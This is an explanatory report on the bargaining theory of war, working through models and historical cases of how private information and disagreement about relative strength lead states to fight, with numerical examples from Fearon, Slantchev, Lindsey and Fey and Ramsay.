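# Disagreement about relative strength as a cause of war, and whether holders of advanced AI would face it

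## Why war is a puzzle and what the bargaining range is

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides, usually states, want the same territory or influence. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and destroys part of what both sides want, so some agreement should leave each of them better off than a war would. Scholars ask why the two sides sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One leading answer is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, so they disagree about who would win.

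The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", a line that Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes as decades ahead of its time. The theory took its present form in the mid-1990s, above all in an article by the political scientist James Fearon. Cunningham, in a short review of a textbook on the subject, calls the bargaining model the dominant theoretical approach to war since that article appeared. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, go further and describe a change of paradigm, which they think the textbooks now confirm. (The textbook they cite is one that Lake co-wrote, and Lake admits to having been an early convert.)

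### A cost that both sides see coming

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that a state's motive for war does not explain why it fights. He accepted that leaders often want land or prestige, judge that war would probably bring it, and think the gain worth the losses. Older accounts largely stopped there. But whatever border the two sides end up with after the fighting, they could have agreed on it beforehand and kept their soldiers alive. War is therefore wasteful in hindsight, even for the winner. Both sides know in advance that fighting will bring losses, even though they cannot foresee the result, so each has a reason to look for a settlement first.

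Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that wars occur because nothing prevents them, as there is no world government. This explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose to when even the winner loses something by fighting. Powell compares this to a problem economists know from labour disputes. A firm and a union both lose money during a strike, though they could have signed the eventual contract on the first day.

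Irrational leaders could explain the puzzle, and so could leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. Fearon considered both explanations important but set them aside, arguing that nobody can tell how much either adds to the risk of war without first knowing what two rational, unified opponents would do.

His illustration uses two people who have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep what they agreed. Either of them can go to war instead. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. The expected value of war to either player is then

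0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30.

Neither player should accept less than $30, and any whole-dollar split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 gives both of them more than that. Both can gain from a deal because war is costly. A war leaves the players with $60 between them, while an agreement leaves them with $100, so they have an extra $40 to divide.

The example also shows why an expected gain from war is not enough to explain one. Suppose the first player holds only $10 of the $100. War is worth $30 to that player, $20 more than it has now. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls such a side dissatisfied: it would rather fight than keep the status quo, so its threat is real. Yet the second player, who also gets only $30 from a war, does far better to hand over $25 and keep $65. The first player's expected gain explains why it makes a demand, but not why the second player would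 refuse. Both players can't be dissatisfied at once if they agree about the odds, because they now hold $100 between them and expect a total of only $60 from war.

### The model

The general version replaces the $100 with a good of size 1, disputed by two sides, A and B. A settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, win or lose, and both amounts are greater than zero.

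A's expected value for war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB by the same reasoning. Now compare each of these with a settlement. A prefers the settlement when

x > p − cA.

B prefers it when 1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to

x < p + cB.

Both conditions hold for every x between p − cA and p + cB. The bargaining range is this set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, which doesn't depend on p, so the range exists however strong or weak A is, as long as fighting costs something. In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and each cost is 0.2, so the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

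Relative strength does decide where the range lies. With the costs held at 0.2 for each side, it moves like this:

| A's chance of winning | A's value for war | B's value for war | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 to 1 |

When A is stronger, it gets a better deal, and both sides still prefer that deal to war. As Lake and Wan write, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. This claim depends on both sides knowing p.

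In the last row, the formula puts the top of the range at 1.1, which is more than the entire good. B would lose more by fighting than by giving up all of it, so B prefers a settlement that gives it nothing to war. Such a settlement is an exclusion, meaning that it gives a party nothing and relies on that party being unable or unwilling to resist.

### Strength, resolve and what each side knows

In this literature, relative strength means p, the probability that a given side would win a war. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Applications* note that p can also be the share of the good that a side expects to hold after the war. A side's expected share is the same under either interpretation, so the model also covers wars that end in a partial victory.

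The model measures each side's cost of war, c, as a share of the value of what is in dispute. Twenty dollars of damage is 0.2 of a $100 prize but only 0.02 of a $1,000 prize. Two states with little to gain from beating each other therefore have high costs in the model, even if a war between them would do little damage. This is also how the model represents resolve, which is a side's willingness to bear the costs of fighting for what is in dispute. A side that cares a great deal about the prize has a low c.

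A change in relative strength changes p and so moves both ends of the range, while a change in B's resolve moves only the upper end, the most that A can take before B would rather fight. If B's cost in the $100 example falls from $20 to $5, B will no longer settle for anything under $45, and A's best possible deal drops from $70 to $55, although neither side's chance of winning has changed.

Private information is something one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Fearon's examples include military capabilities, strategy and tactics, the population's willingness to sustain a long war, and the intentions of third states. Some of these affect p and some affect c.

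### What the three assumptions do

The proof that a range always exists needs three assumptions, and Fearon thought none of them especially strong.

The first assumption is that there is one true probability of victory and that both sides know there is one, even if they don't know what it is. If each player in the $100 example felt certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of the $100 could give both players that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin with a disagreement of this sort. Fearon argues that the bargaining range still exists, but the disagreement hides it. The two players cannot both be certain to win, so at least one of them is wrong. If they are rational, they should realise that there are deals both would prefer to war if they knew the true odds.

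The assumption about risk is that neither side likes to gamble. A risk-neutral player is indifferent between $50 in hand and an even chance of $100, while a risk-averse player prefers the $50. A risk-averse player would accept any split that a risk-neutral player would choose over war, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war. Risk aversion therefore tends to widen the range, and two risk-averse sides would have deals they preferred to war even if fighting took no lives and wasted no resources. A leader who likes to gamble for everything, however, might prefer war to any split. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps staking the state and the regime until both are gone. He doubts that there have been many such leaders, though he allows that Hitler may have been one.

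Finally, the good must be divisible. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and A can have only all of the good or none of it, neither outcome falls inside the range. The standard example is a throne. A quarrel over which prince should rule Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War, and presumably nobody considered having the candidates take turns. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it applies often, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Even a prize that cannot be divided can be awarded by lottery, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts among families.

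Powell used the idea of a lottery to show that the argument doesn't need the assumptions about risk and divisibility. War over an indivisible prize gives it to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and destroys some of its value. If the two sides draw lots at those odds instead, each has the same chance of getting the prize, and none of its value is destroyed. In the $100 example, each player's expected value rises from $30 to $50. The draw is as much of a gamble as the war, so a leader who loves risk has no reason to prefer fighting.

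The two sides lack a way to make the loser accept the result. Powell compares them to firms in a contract dispute, which will prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if their chances are about the same in both and the arbitration is binding. The correction seems right, and it makes the remaining assumption more important. Two sides can draw lots with the same odds as they would have in a war only if they agree on what those odds are.

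### Who gets the savings, and how a deal can fail

The range contains many possible divisions and does not by itself determine which one the two sides will choose. The simplest model of that choice is the ultimatum model, in which one side makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. In Fearon's version, A seizes some of the good and B either lets the seizure stand or goes to war to reverse it. B will accept any share for A up to p + cB. If A knows this figure, it does best to take exactly that much. In the $100 example, A takes $70 and B is left with $30, no more than B would have expected from a war. No war takes place, and A gets the whole $40 that the two sides save by not fighting.

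The result holds even if A is weak. Suppose B would win nine times in ten, with costs still at $20 each. War is now worth $70 to B, so A offers B $70 and keeps $30, which is still better for A than fighting, worth −$10. Powell concludes that, with complete information, the side making the offer always prefers to buy the other off, however large the concession, because it keeps whatever the war would have destroyed. Real crises involve counter-offers and delays, and the side that moves first rarely has this much control over the terms. The model is still useful because it leaves only two explanations for a war, that A misjudged what B would accept or that something outside the model went wrong.

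Fearon's article gives three ways in which rational opponents can miss a deal that both would prefer:

- Private information defeats a deal when each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them, that is, a reason to exaggerate or hide them because doing so brings a better deal or a military advantage.
- A commitment problem defeats a deal when one side would later have reason to break it and no higher authority can hold that side to its word.
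- An indivisible good defeats a deal when none of the few possible ways of settling the dispute falls inside the bargaining range.

Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of these explanations, and Powell's lottery argument turns it into a kind of commitment problem. That leaves private information and commitment problems. This report covers private information, especially about relative strength, first between states and then between actors who might hold advanced AI.

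## Why two sides hold conflicting estimates and do not correct them

Two sides that agree on p can both see where the bargaining range lies. In *The Causes of War* (1973), Blainey studied some three centuries of fighting and concluded that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". When everyone knows who is stronger, he argued, the weaker side gives way. According to the Hoover Institution's review, he was most struck by how optimistic leaders usually are at the start of a war. War is very likely if both sides expect to win easily, and unlikely if neither is confident or both expect a long struggle.

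Blainey objected to explaining wars by miscalculation, because at least one side has misjudged its position on the eve of every war. He called miscalculation "a description masquerading as an explanation". The same objection applies to his own claim that disagreement about relative strength causes war, unless we can explain why the two sides disagree and why they do not correct their estimates.

He also used "strength" broadly. His list of what leaders weigh includes armed force and the ability to use it where the fighting will be, but also the likely behaviour of outside nations, unity at home, memories of earlier wars, the economy, ideology and the leaders' personalities. In the bargaining model, some of these affect p and others affect resolve. Fearon narrowed relative strength to p, which makes it possible to calculate how much disagreement would prevent a deal.

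### When disagreement rules out a deal

Let p be A's own estimate of its chance of winning, and let r be B's estimate of B's chance. As before, A accepts a share x only if it is more than p − cA. B wants more than r − cB for itself, so x must be less than 1 − r + cB. Some share meets both conditions only if p − cA is smaller than 1 − r + cB, which rearranges to

p + r − 1 < cA + cB.

The true chances of the two sides add up to one. The left-hand side is therefore the amount by which their estimates, taken together, are too high. Mutual optimism means that this amount is greater than zero. It does not rule out a deal by itself, because the costs of war leave some room. Once p + r − 1 exceeds cA + cB, though, no division satisfies both sides. In the game with $100 to divide and war costs of $20 each, it works out like this:

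| Each player's estimate of its own chance | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Deals left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $30 | $70 | $30 to $70 |
| 0.6 | $40 | $60 | $40 to $60 |
| 0.7 | $50 | $50 | only an even split, no better than war |
| 0.8 | $60 | $40 | none |

Two sides can be mutually optimistic even if one expects to lose. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B, which knows it is weaker, puts its own at 0.3. The estimates add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. If war costs each side $20, they can still agree on a deal that gives A between $70 and $90. If war costs each side only $5, A insists on at least $85 and B on at least $25, which together exceed the $100 available. A smaller disagreement can therefore cause war when war costs less.

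Slantchev (2014), in *Rationalist Theories of War*, sets up the problem a little differently. A is either strong, with a probability pH of winning, or weak, with a lower probability pL, and nobody knows which. A believes that it is strong with probability qA, while B believes that A is strong with probability qB. A therefore puts its chance of winning at pL + qA(pH − pL), and B puts A's chance at pL + qB(pH − pL). The gap between them is (qA − qB)(pH − pL), and there is no deal when

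(qA − qB)(pH − pL) > cA + cB.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.9 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A is 90% sure that it is strong, and B is 90% sure that A is weak. Their estimates of A's chance of winning then differ by 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is more than the combined costs of 0.4, so bargaining fails. If being strong would raise A's chance only to 0.7, the same beliefs produce a gap of 0.32, which leaves a narrow range of settlements, from 0.46 to 0.54, that both sides would accept. Disagreement about a new weapon or an untested army is therefore dangerous only if its quality would greatly affect who wins.

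The formula also separates disagreement from uncertainty. If qA and qB are equal, the gap is zero, even when both sides have no idea whether A is strong. Two leaders who each put their own chance of winning at 50% are as unsure as possible about who would win, but their estimates add up to one, so the bargaining range is intact. This uncertainty may even keep the peace. *When Does War Transpire?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises work by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who argue that states dislike ambiguity and tend to avoid wars whose outcome they cannot judge.

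Disagreement about p is also not necessary for war, as Fearon pointed out against Blainey. Two sides can agree on the odds of winning and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. This objection is stronger against the narrow meaning of strength than against Blainey's own list of factors, which included things like the memory of past suffering.

### Where the disagreement comes from

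Fearon gave three possible sources of conflicting estimates. One is emotion, since leaders may come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. Another is the complexity of war, since analysts in two countries can look at the same tanks and doctrine and reach different conclusions about how a battle would go. The third is private information.

Fearon counts disagreement about relative strength as fully rational only when it comes from private information. He relied on the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs about an uncertain event (the common prior assumption, which other scholars dispute). On this assumption, if two sides have the same evidence and still disagree, at least one of them has reasoned badly. Fearon called it entirely plausible that two sides disagree because war is complex,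 but he classed this explanation as bounded rationality, meaning that people do their best with a problem too hard for them.

By this standard Blainey was not a rationalist, though readers often take him for one. He attributed optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and blamed patriotic fervour, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. He also found that wars became more likely as people grew hopeful about an economic recovery, which fits a theory of moods much better than a theory of military secrets.

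Private information alone does not explain war either. A general who knows that the other side has secrets should distrust any estimate made without them. If both sides shared their secrets, they would arrive at the same estimate and see the deals that both prefer to fighting. Economists who study lawsuits similarly first explained costly trials by the parties' different expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to what each party privately knew about its case. Scholars in both fields then have to explain why the parties keep their information to themselves.

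### Why talking does not settle it

Each side wants to avoid war, but it also wants a good deal, so it may misrepresent what it knows. A weak state can exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight to win concessions or deter a challenge. A strong state may hide its strength if revealing it would help the other side prepare or would make a first strike less effective. Governments can also hide their willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor, as German leaders did in July 1914.

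To see whether talk could help, Fearon added a step to the ultimatum model. Before A makes its demand, B can announce anything it likes without penalty, which game theorists call cheap talk. Suppose A would take $70 from a B that admits a war would cost it $20, but only $55 from a B that says $5. Then a B with costs of $20 will also say $5, because the lie leaves it with $45 instead of $30. Every B therefore makes the same announcement, and A learns nothing from it. Fearon proved that A will make the same demand regardless of what B says, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, and that the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

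The result applies to a single dispute over a single issue. Fearon noted that states that deal with each other often enough may tell the truth to protect their reputations. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) found that when two issues are in dispute, a state's statements about its resolve can greatly change the other side's beliefs and actions, even if making them carries no direct penalty. A threat over an issue is most convincing when the target cares strongly about that issue, presumably because a bluffer would have demanded something easier to get.

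B can be more convincing if it goes beyond talk and sends a costly signal, an action that a weaker or less resolved side would not find worth taking. Fearon's examples of possible signals are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass the leader at home if they proved empty. In the example above, a B with costs of $20 gains $15 by passing for a more resolved one, so the signal has to cost it more than $15 to deter it from bluffing.

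The actions that best show a state's resolve are often dangerous. A step that creates a real risk of war is convincing because a resolved state fears war less than an unresolved one, and so is more willing to take such a step. Mobilising an army publicly also makes it harder to back down. A rational government may accept some chance of a war it does not want in order to show that it would fight one, so signalling can raise the risk of war.

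### Why a strong side may prefer to stay hidden

Sometimes a strong side can easily prove its strength. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes a siege in the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, had already refused several such demands and had no reason to believe this one, so he proposed to see the Confederate force for himself. The Confederate general Simon Buckner rode along the lines with him, Wilder counted the guns, and the garrison surrendered without another battle.

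If proof were always this easy, private information about strength would rarely cause a war in the standard model. Strong sides would show their forces, and any side that declined to would reveal its weakness. Lindsey argues that this often does not happen because the probability of winning depends on how the two sides fight. In his model, an attacker can use a direct strategy, whose prospects both sides know, or an indirect one, whose prospects only the attacker knows. The defender has to choose which to prepare for and does better if it guesses right. An attacker that reveals what it can do may get a settlement, but it loses the chance to fight an opponent who has guessed wrong. The attacker therefore keeps its secret and fights when surprise is worth more to it than its share of the savings from peace, even though it could have proved what it can do without spending anything.

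This applies to weak attackers as well as strong ones. In 1943 the Allies intended to invade Sicily and had no realistic plan for Greece. They deceived the Germans into thinking that a large army in the eastern Mediterranean was about to land in Greece. Because the Germans overestimated what the Allies could do, they moved forces away from Sicily and weakened its defence. In Lindsey's model, such overestimates can also cause wars. A worried defender offers more, but the increase may be smaller than what the attacker can gain by exploiting the defender's misplaced forces. War can therefore result from one side's excessive pessimism as well as from the optimism that Blainey described.

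Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, had already found a reason for a strong side to pretend to be weak during negotiations. In his model, A knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a single demand. If B refuses, war follows, but B first decides whether to buy extra forces, which are worth the money only against a strong A. A strong A therefore wants B to believe it is strong while they bargain, but to doubt this if they fight.

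Some illustrative numbers show how A deals with this. Against a B that has not armed, a strong A wins with probability 0.9 and a weak one with 0.3. If B arms, these fall to 0.6 and 0.25. War costs each side 0.05 of the prize, arming costs B another 0.1, and B starts out thinking that A is as likely to be strong as weak. Slantchev's formulas then give an equilibrium with two demands:

- A weak A always asks for 0.47.
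- A strong A asks for 0.75 three times in four, and asks for 0.47 the rest of the time.

After the larger demand, B knows that A is strong, and arms if it refuses. After the smaller one, B thinks there is only a 20% chance that A is strong, and does not arm. A strong A that makes the smaller demand gets 0.47 if B accepts. If B refuses, A fights an unprepared opponent, and the war is worth 0.85 to it instead of the 0.55 it would get against a prepared one. Because 0.47 is less than 0.55, a strong A in this example would feign weakness only if there was a fair chance that B would refuse.

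Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that the more B stands to lose by being caught unprepared, the less often A feigns weakness. B also sees the danger and arms on less suspicion, so A has to ask for less to seem harmless.

His historical case is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were deciding whether to advance into North Korea and unify the country. China threatened to intervene, but American officials saw none of the preparations that a serious threat would require and concluded that the risk was small. In late November the American command, which had more than 440,000 troops, thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". But China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea, with orders to stay camouflaged by day and to freeze if an aircraft passed overhead. General Douglas MacArthur began his final offensive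 on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

Thomas Schelling wondered why China did not enter the war openly and early, which might have stopped the advance without a battle. Slantchev answers that a visible army would have been exposed to American air power, and Washington might also have sent more forces. China gave up some chance of deterring the Americans to do better if deterrence failed. Some historians disagree, and think Chinese leaders wanted to fight anyway, in which case they sacrificed nothing by keeping their army hidden. Either way, American officials took the absence of a signal as evidence of weakness, just as costly-signalling theory recommends, and they were badly wrong.

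Lindsey points out that Slantchev's strong side would still reveal its strength if it could do so believably and without loss, because it would then be sure of the settlement that its larger demand wins only some of the time. So on Slantchev's account a ride like Wilder's would bring peace, whereas on Lindsey's the strong side might not offer one.

Fearon assumed that states have military secrets. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, asked where the secrets come from. Their two sides start with no private information. Each invests in its military and then they bargain, knowing that the outcome of a war would depend on what both have built. In a large class of models, each side has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact level of arms, even though this creates a risk of war. For example, if side B were certain that side A kept a large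 army, B would always settle, and A could secretly save money by keeping a small one. B can work this out too, so it can't remain certain. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains both why states spend so much on secrecy and why they so often disagree about the military balance. According to Lindsey, though, they also found that peace is possible if states can perfectly reveal what they have built.

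Some states do reveal secret capabilities. A weapon kept completely secret can't impress an adversary. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, describes long peacetime competition as a setting in which disclosure can benefit a state. Whether it does depends on how unusual the capability is and how the rival is likely to respond.

### Leaders who misjudge their own side

The models of bluffing and secrecy assume that a state knows its own strength. But a leader relies on officials to assess the army, and they may want something different from what the leader wants. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis, 2021), an early draft, models how this can lead to war. The leader of A does not know A's strength and relies on an intelligence agency that values victory more than the leader does. B's leader knows the strength of both sides. Davis admits that this assumption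 is implausible and makes it only to show that A's ignorance of its own strength is enough to cause a war.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if its forces are strong, 0.5 if they are middling and zero if they are weak, and that war costs each side 0.1. With middling forces, A could get a settlement worth 0.6. The agency values victory at one and a half times its worth to the leader, so it values the war at 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.65. It therefore prefers war to the settlement and reports middling forces as strong. It reports weak forces truthfully because it would gain nothing from certain defeat.

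The leader knows about this bias but can't correct for it. If strong and middling forces were equally likely initially, a report of "strong" leaves the chances even. The leader can demand 0.6, which B will accept in either case, or 0.85, which B will accept only if A is strong. A rational leader demands 0.85, because it is worth 0.625 on average, even counting the wars. If A's forces are middling, B refuses and war follows. With an agency that shares the leader's preferences, there is an equilibrium in which the agency reports honestly and there is no war.

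Davis speculates that Donald Trump may have had a strategic reason to disregard his briefings, since many of his officials did not share his aims. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, examines a different problem with the advice leaders get: it is often more certain than the evidence allows. He argues that well-founded certainty about an opponent makes war less likely, but false certainty can make it more likely. He expects false certainty most often when estimates are made without the officials who run a state's diplomacy, or when the leader has no combat experience. False certainty can also lead two sides to disagree when both should be uncertain.

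### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about relative strength is the Russo-Japanese War. Russia and Japan were competing for control of Korea and Manchuria, and during 1903 they exchanged proposals for dividing their interests there. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Tsar's government made no real concessions.

Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers thought so too. They didn't want a war, which they saw as a costly diversion of resources to the wrong part of the world. They simply thought that Japan was too weak to dare attack and would have to settle for less. (Blainey rejected a popular story in which Russia went to war to distract its people from troubles at home. As The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War* notes, it relies on an alleged remark by the interior minister, V. K. Plehve.)

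At the imperial council in Tokyo that decided for war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning, provided that it attacked immediately. Few senior figures were highly confident, and the navy asked for two more weeks to improve its odds at sea. Although Japan was not especially optimistic, the two sides' estimates add up to 1.4 if "almost certainly" means 0.9. No settlement could then satisfy both governments unless they expected their combined losses from fighting to be worth at least 40% of what was in dispute.

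Japan had good grounds for its estimate that Russia could not see. Its intelligence service, which was much better than Russia's, had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region, and it had based its offensive plan on that picture. Japan also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved its own army, which had hardly been tested. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, was the only European power with a good idea of this improvement.

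Almost all historians who have studied the case closely agree, according to Fearon, that the Japanese government did not want war for its own sake and would have compromised if Russia had. The Russians might have compromised if Japan had shown them that they were likely to do worse than they expected. But they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, since Japan would have said the same if the army had been poor. The most persuasive evidence was Japan's plan, but the chief of staff's estimate of even odds depended on attacking at once, so revealing the plan would have reduced Japan's chance of winning. Japan kept the plan secret, attacked that month, and won the war the following year.

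When Fearon wrote in 1995, nobody had worked out a theory of why states hide their strength, and he offered the case as a plausible illustration. Slantchev and Lindsey have since worked out much of that theory. It is less clear that secrecy explains the Russian side of the disagreement. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians derided the Japanese military, and that Japan's policy of concealment may have been the reason. But that contempt could equally have been one of the moods Blainey describes.

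Fearon proposed a way to tell whether these disagreements come from military secrets or from the difficulty of judging a war. If private information about strength often matters, rational leaders should conclude that an opponent who refuses to back down is stronger than they had thought, and diplomatic records should show them saying so. He found it very common for leaders to change their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight, but he knew of no clear case, in any international crisis, in which they had reasoned this way about its strength. He accepted that the complexity of war, and people's limited ability to judge it, might therefore cause more of these disagreements than military secrets do.

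## How a rational demand can end in war

The ultimatum model shows how it can be rational for a side to risk war by offering less than would guarantee peace, in the hope that the other side will accept. Fearon first analysed the model in his 1992 doctoral thesis, and in his 1995 article he treated the costs of war as private information. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, treats military strength as the private information instead, because that is closer to what Blainey had in mind.

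The two sides are S, which is satisfied with the status quo and makes the offer, and D, which would rather fight than keep the status quo. D knows its own strength. If D is strong, it wins a war with probability ph, and if it is weak, it wins with a lower probability, pw. S knows both probabilities but not which applies, and believes that D is strong with probability q.

### The choice between two offers

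D accepts any share worth at least as much to it as war, which means ph − cD if it is strong and pw − cD if it is weak. S therefore has only two offers to consider:

- The high offer, ph − cD, is just enough for a strong D. A weak D accepts it too, so S keeps 1 − ph + cD for certain.
- The low offer, pw − cD, is just enough for a weak D. If D is weak, S keeps 1 − pw + cD. If D is strong, it refuses, and S gets the value of a war against a strong opponent, 1 − ph − cS.

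Any offer between these two gives a weak D more than it needs to accept, and a strong D would still reject it. Any offer below both makes war certain, and S can always do better than that.

Compared with the high offer, the low one gains S an extra ph − pw if D is weak. If D is strong, it costs S cD + cS, because S bears its own cost of war and also loses the saving it would have made from D's wish to avoid one. The low offer is at least as good for S when

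(1 − q)(ph − pw) ≥ q(cD + cS),

which rearranges to q ≤ k, where

k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS).

This is the risk-return trade-off, the choice between a generous offer that is sure to succeed and a stingier one that may not. S gambles on the low offer when q is at or below k, and war follows if D turns out to be strong. (At exactly k, S is indifferent.)

Suppose a strong D wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. The high offer is then 0.6 and the low offer 0.3, and k is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If S thinks that D is as likely to be strong as weak, q is 0.5, so S offers 0.3 and the chance of war is one half. Other beliefs give these results:

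| S's belief that D is strong | S's value from offering 0.6 | S's value from offering 0.3 | What S offers | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.3 | 59% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.6 | none |

The risk of war is greatest when S is almost worried enough to make the concessions that would prevent it. If S were slightly more worried, it would make them and the risk would disappear.

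Higher costs make the gamble less attractive. If war costs each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, k falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so an S with a q of 0.5 now makes the high offer and there is no war. The high offer itself falls to 0.5, because D also has more to lose.

The threshold depends on the gap between ph and pw and not on how high they are. If D's two possible chances of winning were 0.5 and 0.2, k would still be 0.6. (If pw were no higher than cD, a weak D would accept even an offer of nothing.)

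### A deal that both would have taken

In the example with costs of 0.1, S expects D to win with probability 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. S therefore puts its own chance at 0.45, and war is worth 0.35 to it after costs. It would rather give D anything up to 0.65 than fight, and a strong D would rather take anything above 0.6 than fight. Even on the beliefs they hold before S makes its offer, both sides prefer any division between 0.6 and 0.65 to war. This narrow bargaining range exists because their estimates of their own chances add up to 1.15, and the excess of 0.15 is smaller than their combined costs of 0.2.

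S can see that giving D 0.6 would guarantee peace and would be better than a war. But that deal leaves S with 0.4, while demanding more is a gamble that may or may not lead to war and is worth 0.45 on average. S may therefore end up fighting a war it could have avoided, even if it made no mistake and its even odds were exactly right. Slantchev and Tarar call this war through mutual optimism, though other scholars dispute the label.

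If D refuses, S learns that D is strong. War is now worth only 0.2 to S, which would rather offer 0.6, but the ultimatum model allows only one offer. Slantchev and Tarar show that S might not avoid war even with a second chance, using a D that can have three levels of strength. Suppose D wins with probability 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, all three are equally likely, and costs are again 0.1 each. S's best opening offer is 0.15, which only the weakest D accepts. After a refusal, S thinks D is as likely to be very strong as moderately strong. If S could make one more final offer, it would risk war again by offering 0.4, which is worth 0.375 to it on average, because the 0.65 needed to guarantee peace would leave it only 0.35.

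Whether the gamble occurs depends on how the two sides bargain. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge that when neither side has all the bargaining power, some equilibria don't involve the gamble. That raises the question of whether a better way of negotiating could always prevent these wars.

### Uncertainty about strength and uncertainty about resolve

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found that the answer depends on whether the sides are uncertain about resolve or about strength. Their example of uncertainty about resolve is Britain in the 1930s, when the Foreign Office had a fairly good idea of Germany's armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Their example of uncertainty about strength is the Arab-Israeli War of 1973. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if they attacked, but they did not know how well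 its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

D's resolve affects only what war is worth to D, while its strength also affects what war is worth to S. To see why this matters, suppose instead that everyone knows D would win with probability 0.7, but only D knows whether its cost of war is 0.1 or 0.4. War is then worth 0.6 or 0.3 to D, as before. If S makes an ultimatum, it chooses between the same two offers and gambles at the same threshold.

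But war is now worth 0.2 to S whichever kind of D it faces. An arbitrator could propose giving D 0.7 and S 0.3, matching the odds of winning that both sides accept. Each side would agree, because it would get its expected share from a war without bearing the costs of fighting. This works however small those costs are. Fey and Ramsay prove that when only costs are private information, there is always some procedure that can guarantee peace.

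When strength is uncertain, the sides have no shared odds for the arbitrator to use. If D gets 0.7, S is left with 0.3, less than the 0.35 it expects from war. If D gets 0.55, its average chance of winning, a strong D will fight. Both S and a strong D would accept a share for D only between 0.6 and 0.65, and that range exists only because each side would lose enough by fighting. If each side lost 0.05 by fighting, a strong D would insist on at least 0.65 and S would give up no more than 0.60.

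Fey and Ramsay show that in such a case no procedure can guarantee peace. To cover every procedure, they use a result from economics called the revelation principle. For any negotiation, we can imagine a referee who asks each side in private how strong it is, and then announces the outcome that the negotiation would have produced. If the two sides were bargaining in their own interests, neither gains by lying to this referee. So if no referee who gets honest answers can guarantee peace, no negotiation can.

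A referee who guarantees peace must give D the same share on average whatever strength D reports. Otherwise a weak D would claim to be strong, since there would be no risk of war to deter the lie. The strongest possible D must find that share acceptable, or it would fight. The same is true of S if it has private information. So no referee can guarantee peace when the smallest shares that the strongest possible D and the strongest possible S would accept add up to more than the whole good.

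In Fey and Ramsay's model this happens when the combined costs of war are below a critical value. That value is p + r − 1, the measure of mutual optimism, for the strongest version of each side. In the example it is 0.15, which gives three cases:

| Combined costs of war | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.15 | No procedure can guarantee peace |
| From 0.15 to 0.3 | A fixed division would keep the peace, but S's ultimatum risks war |
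| Above 0.3 | Even S's ultimatum keeps the peace |

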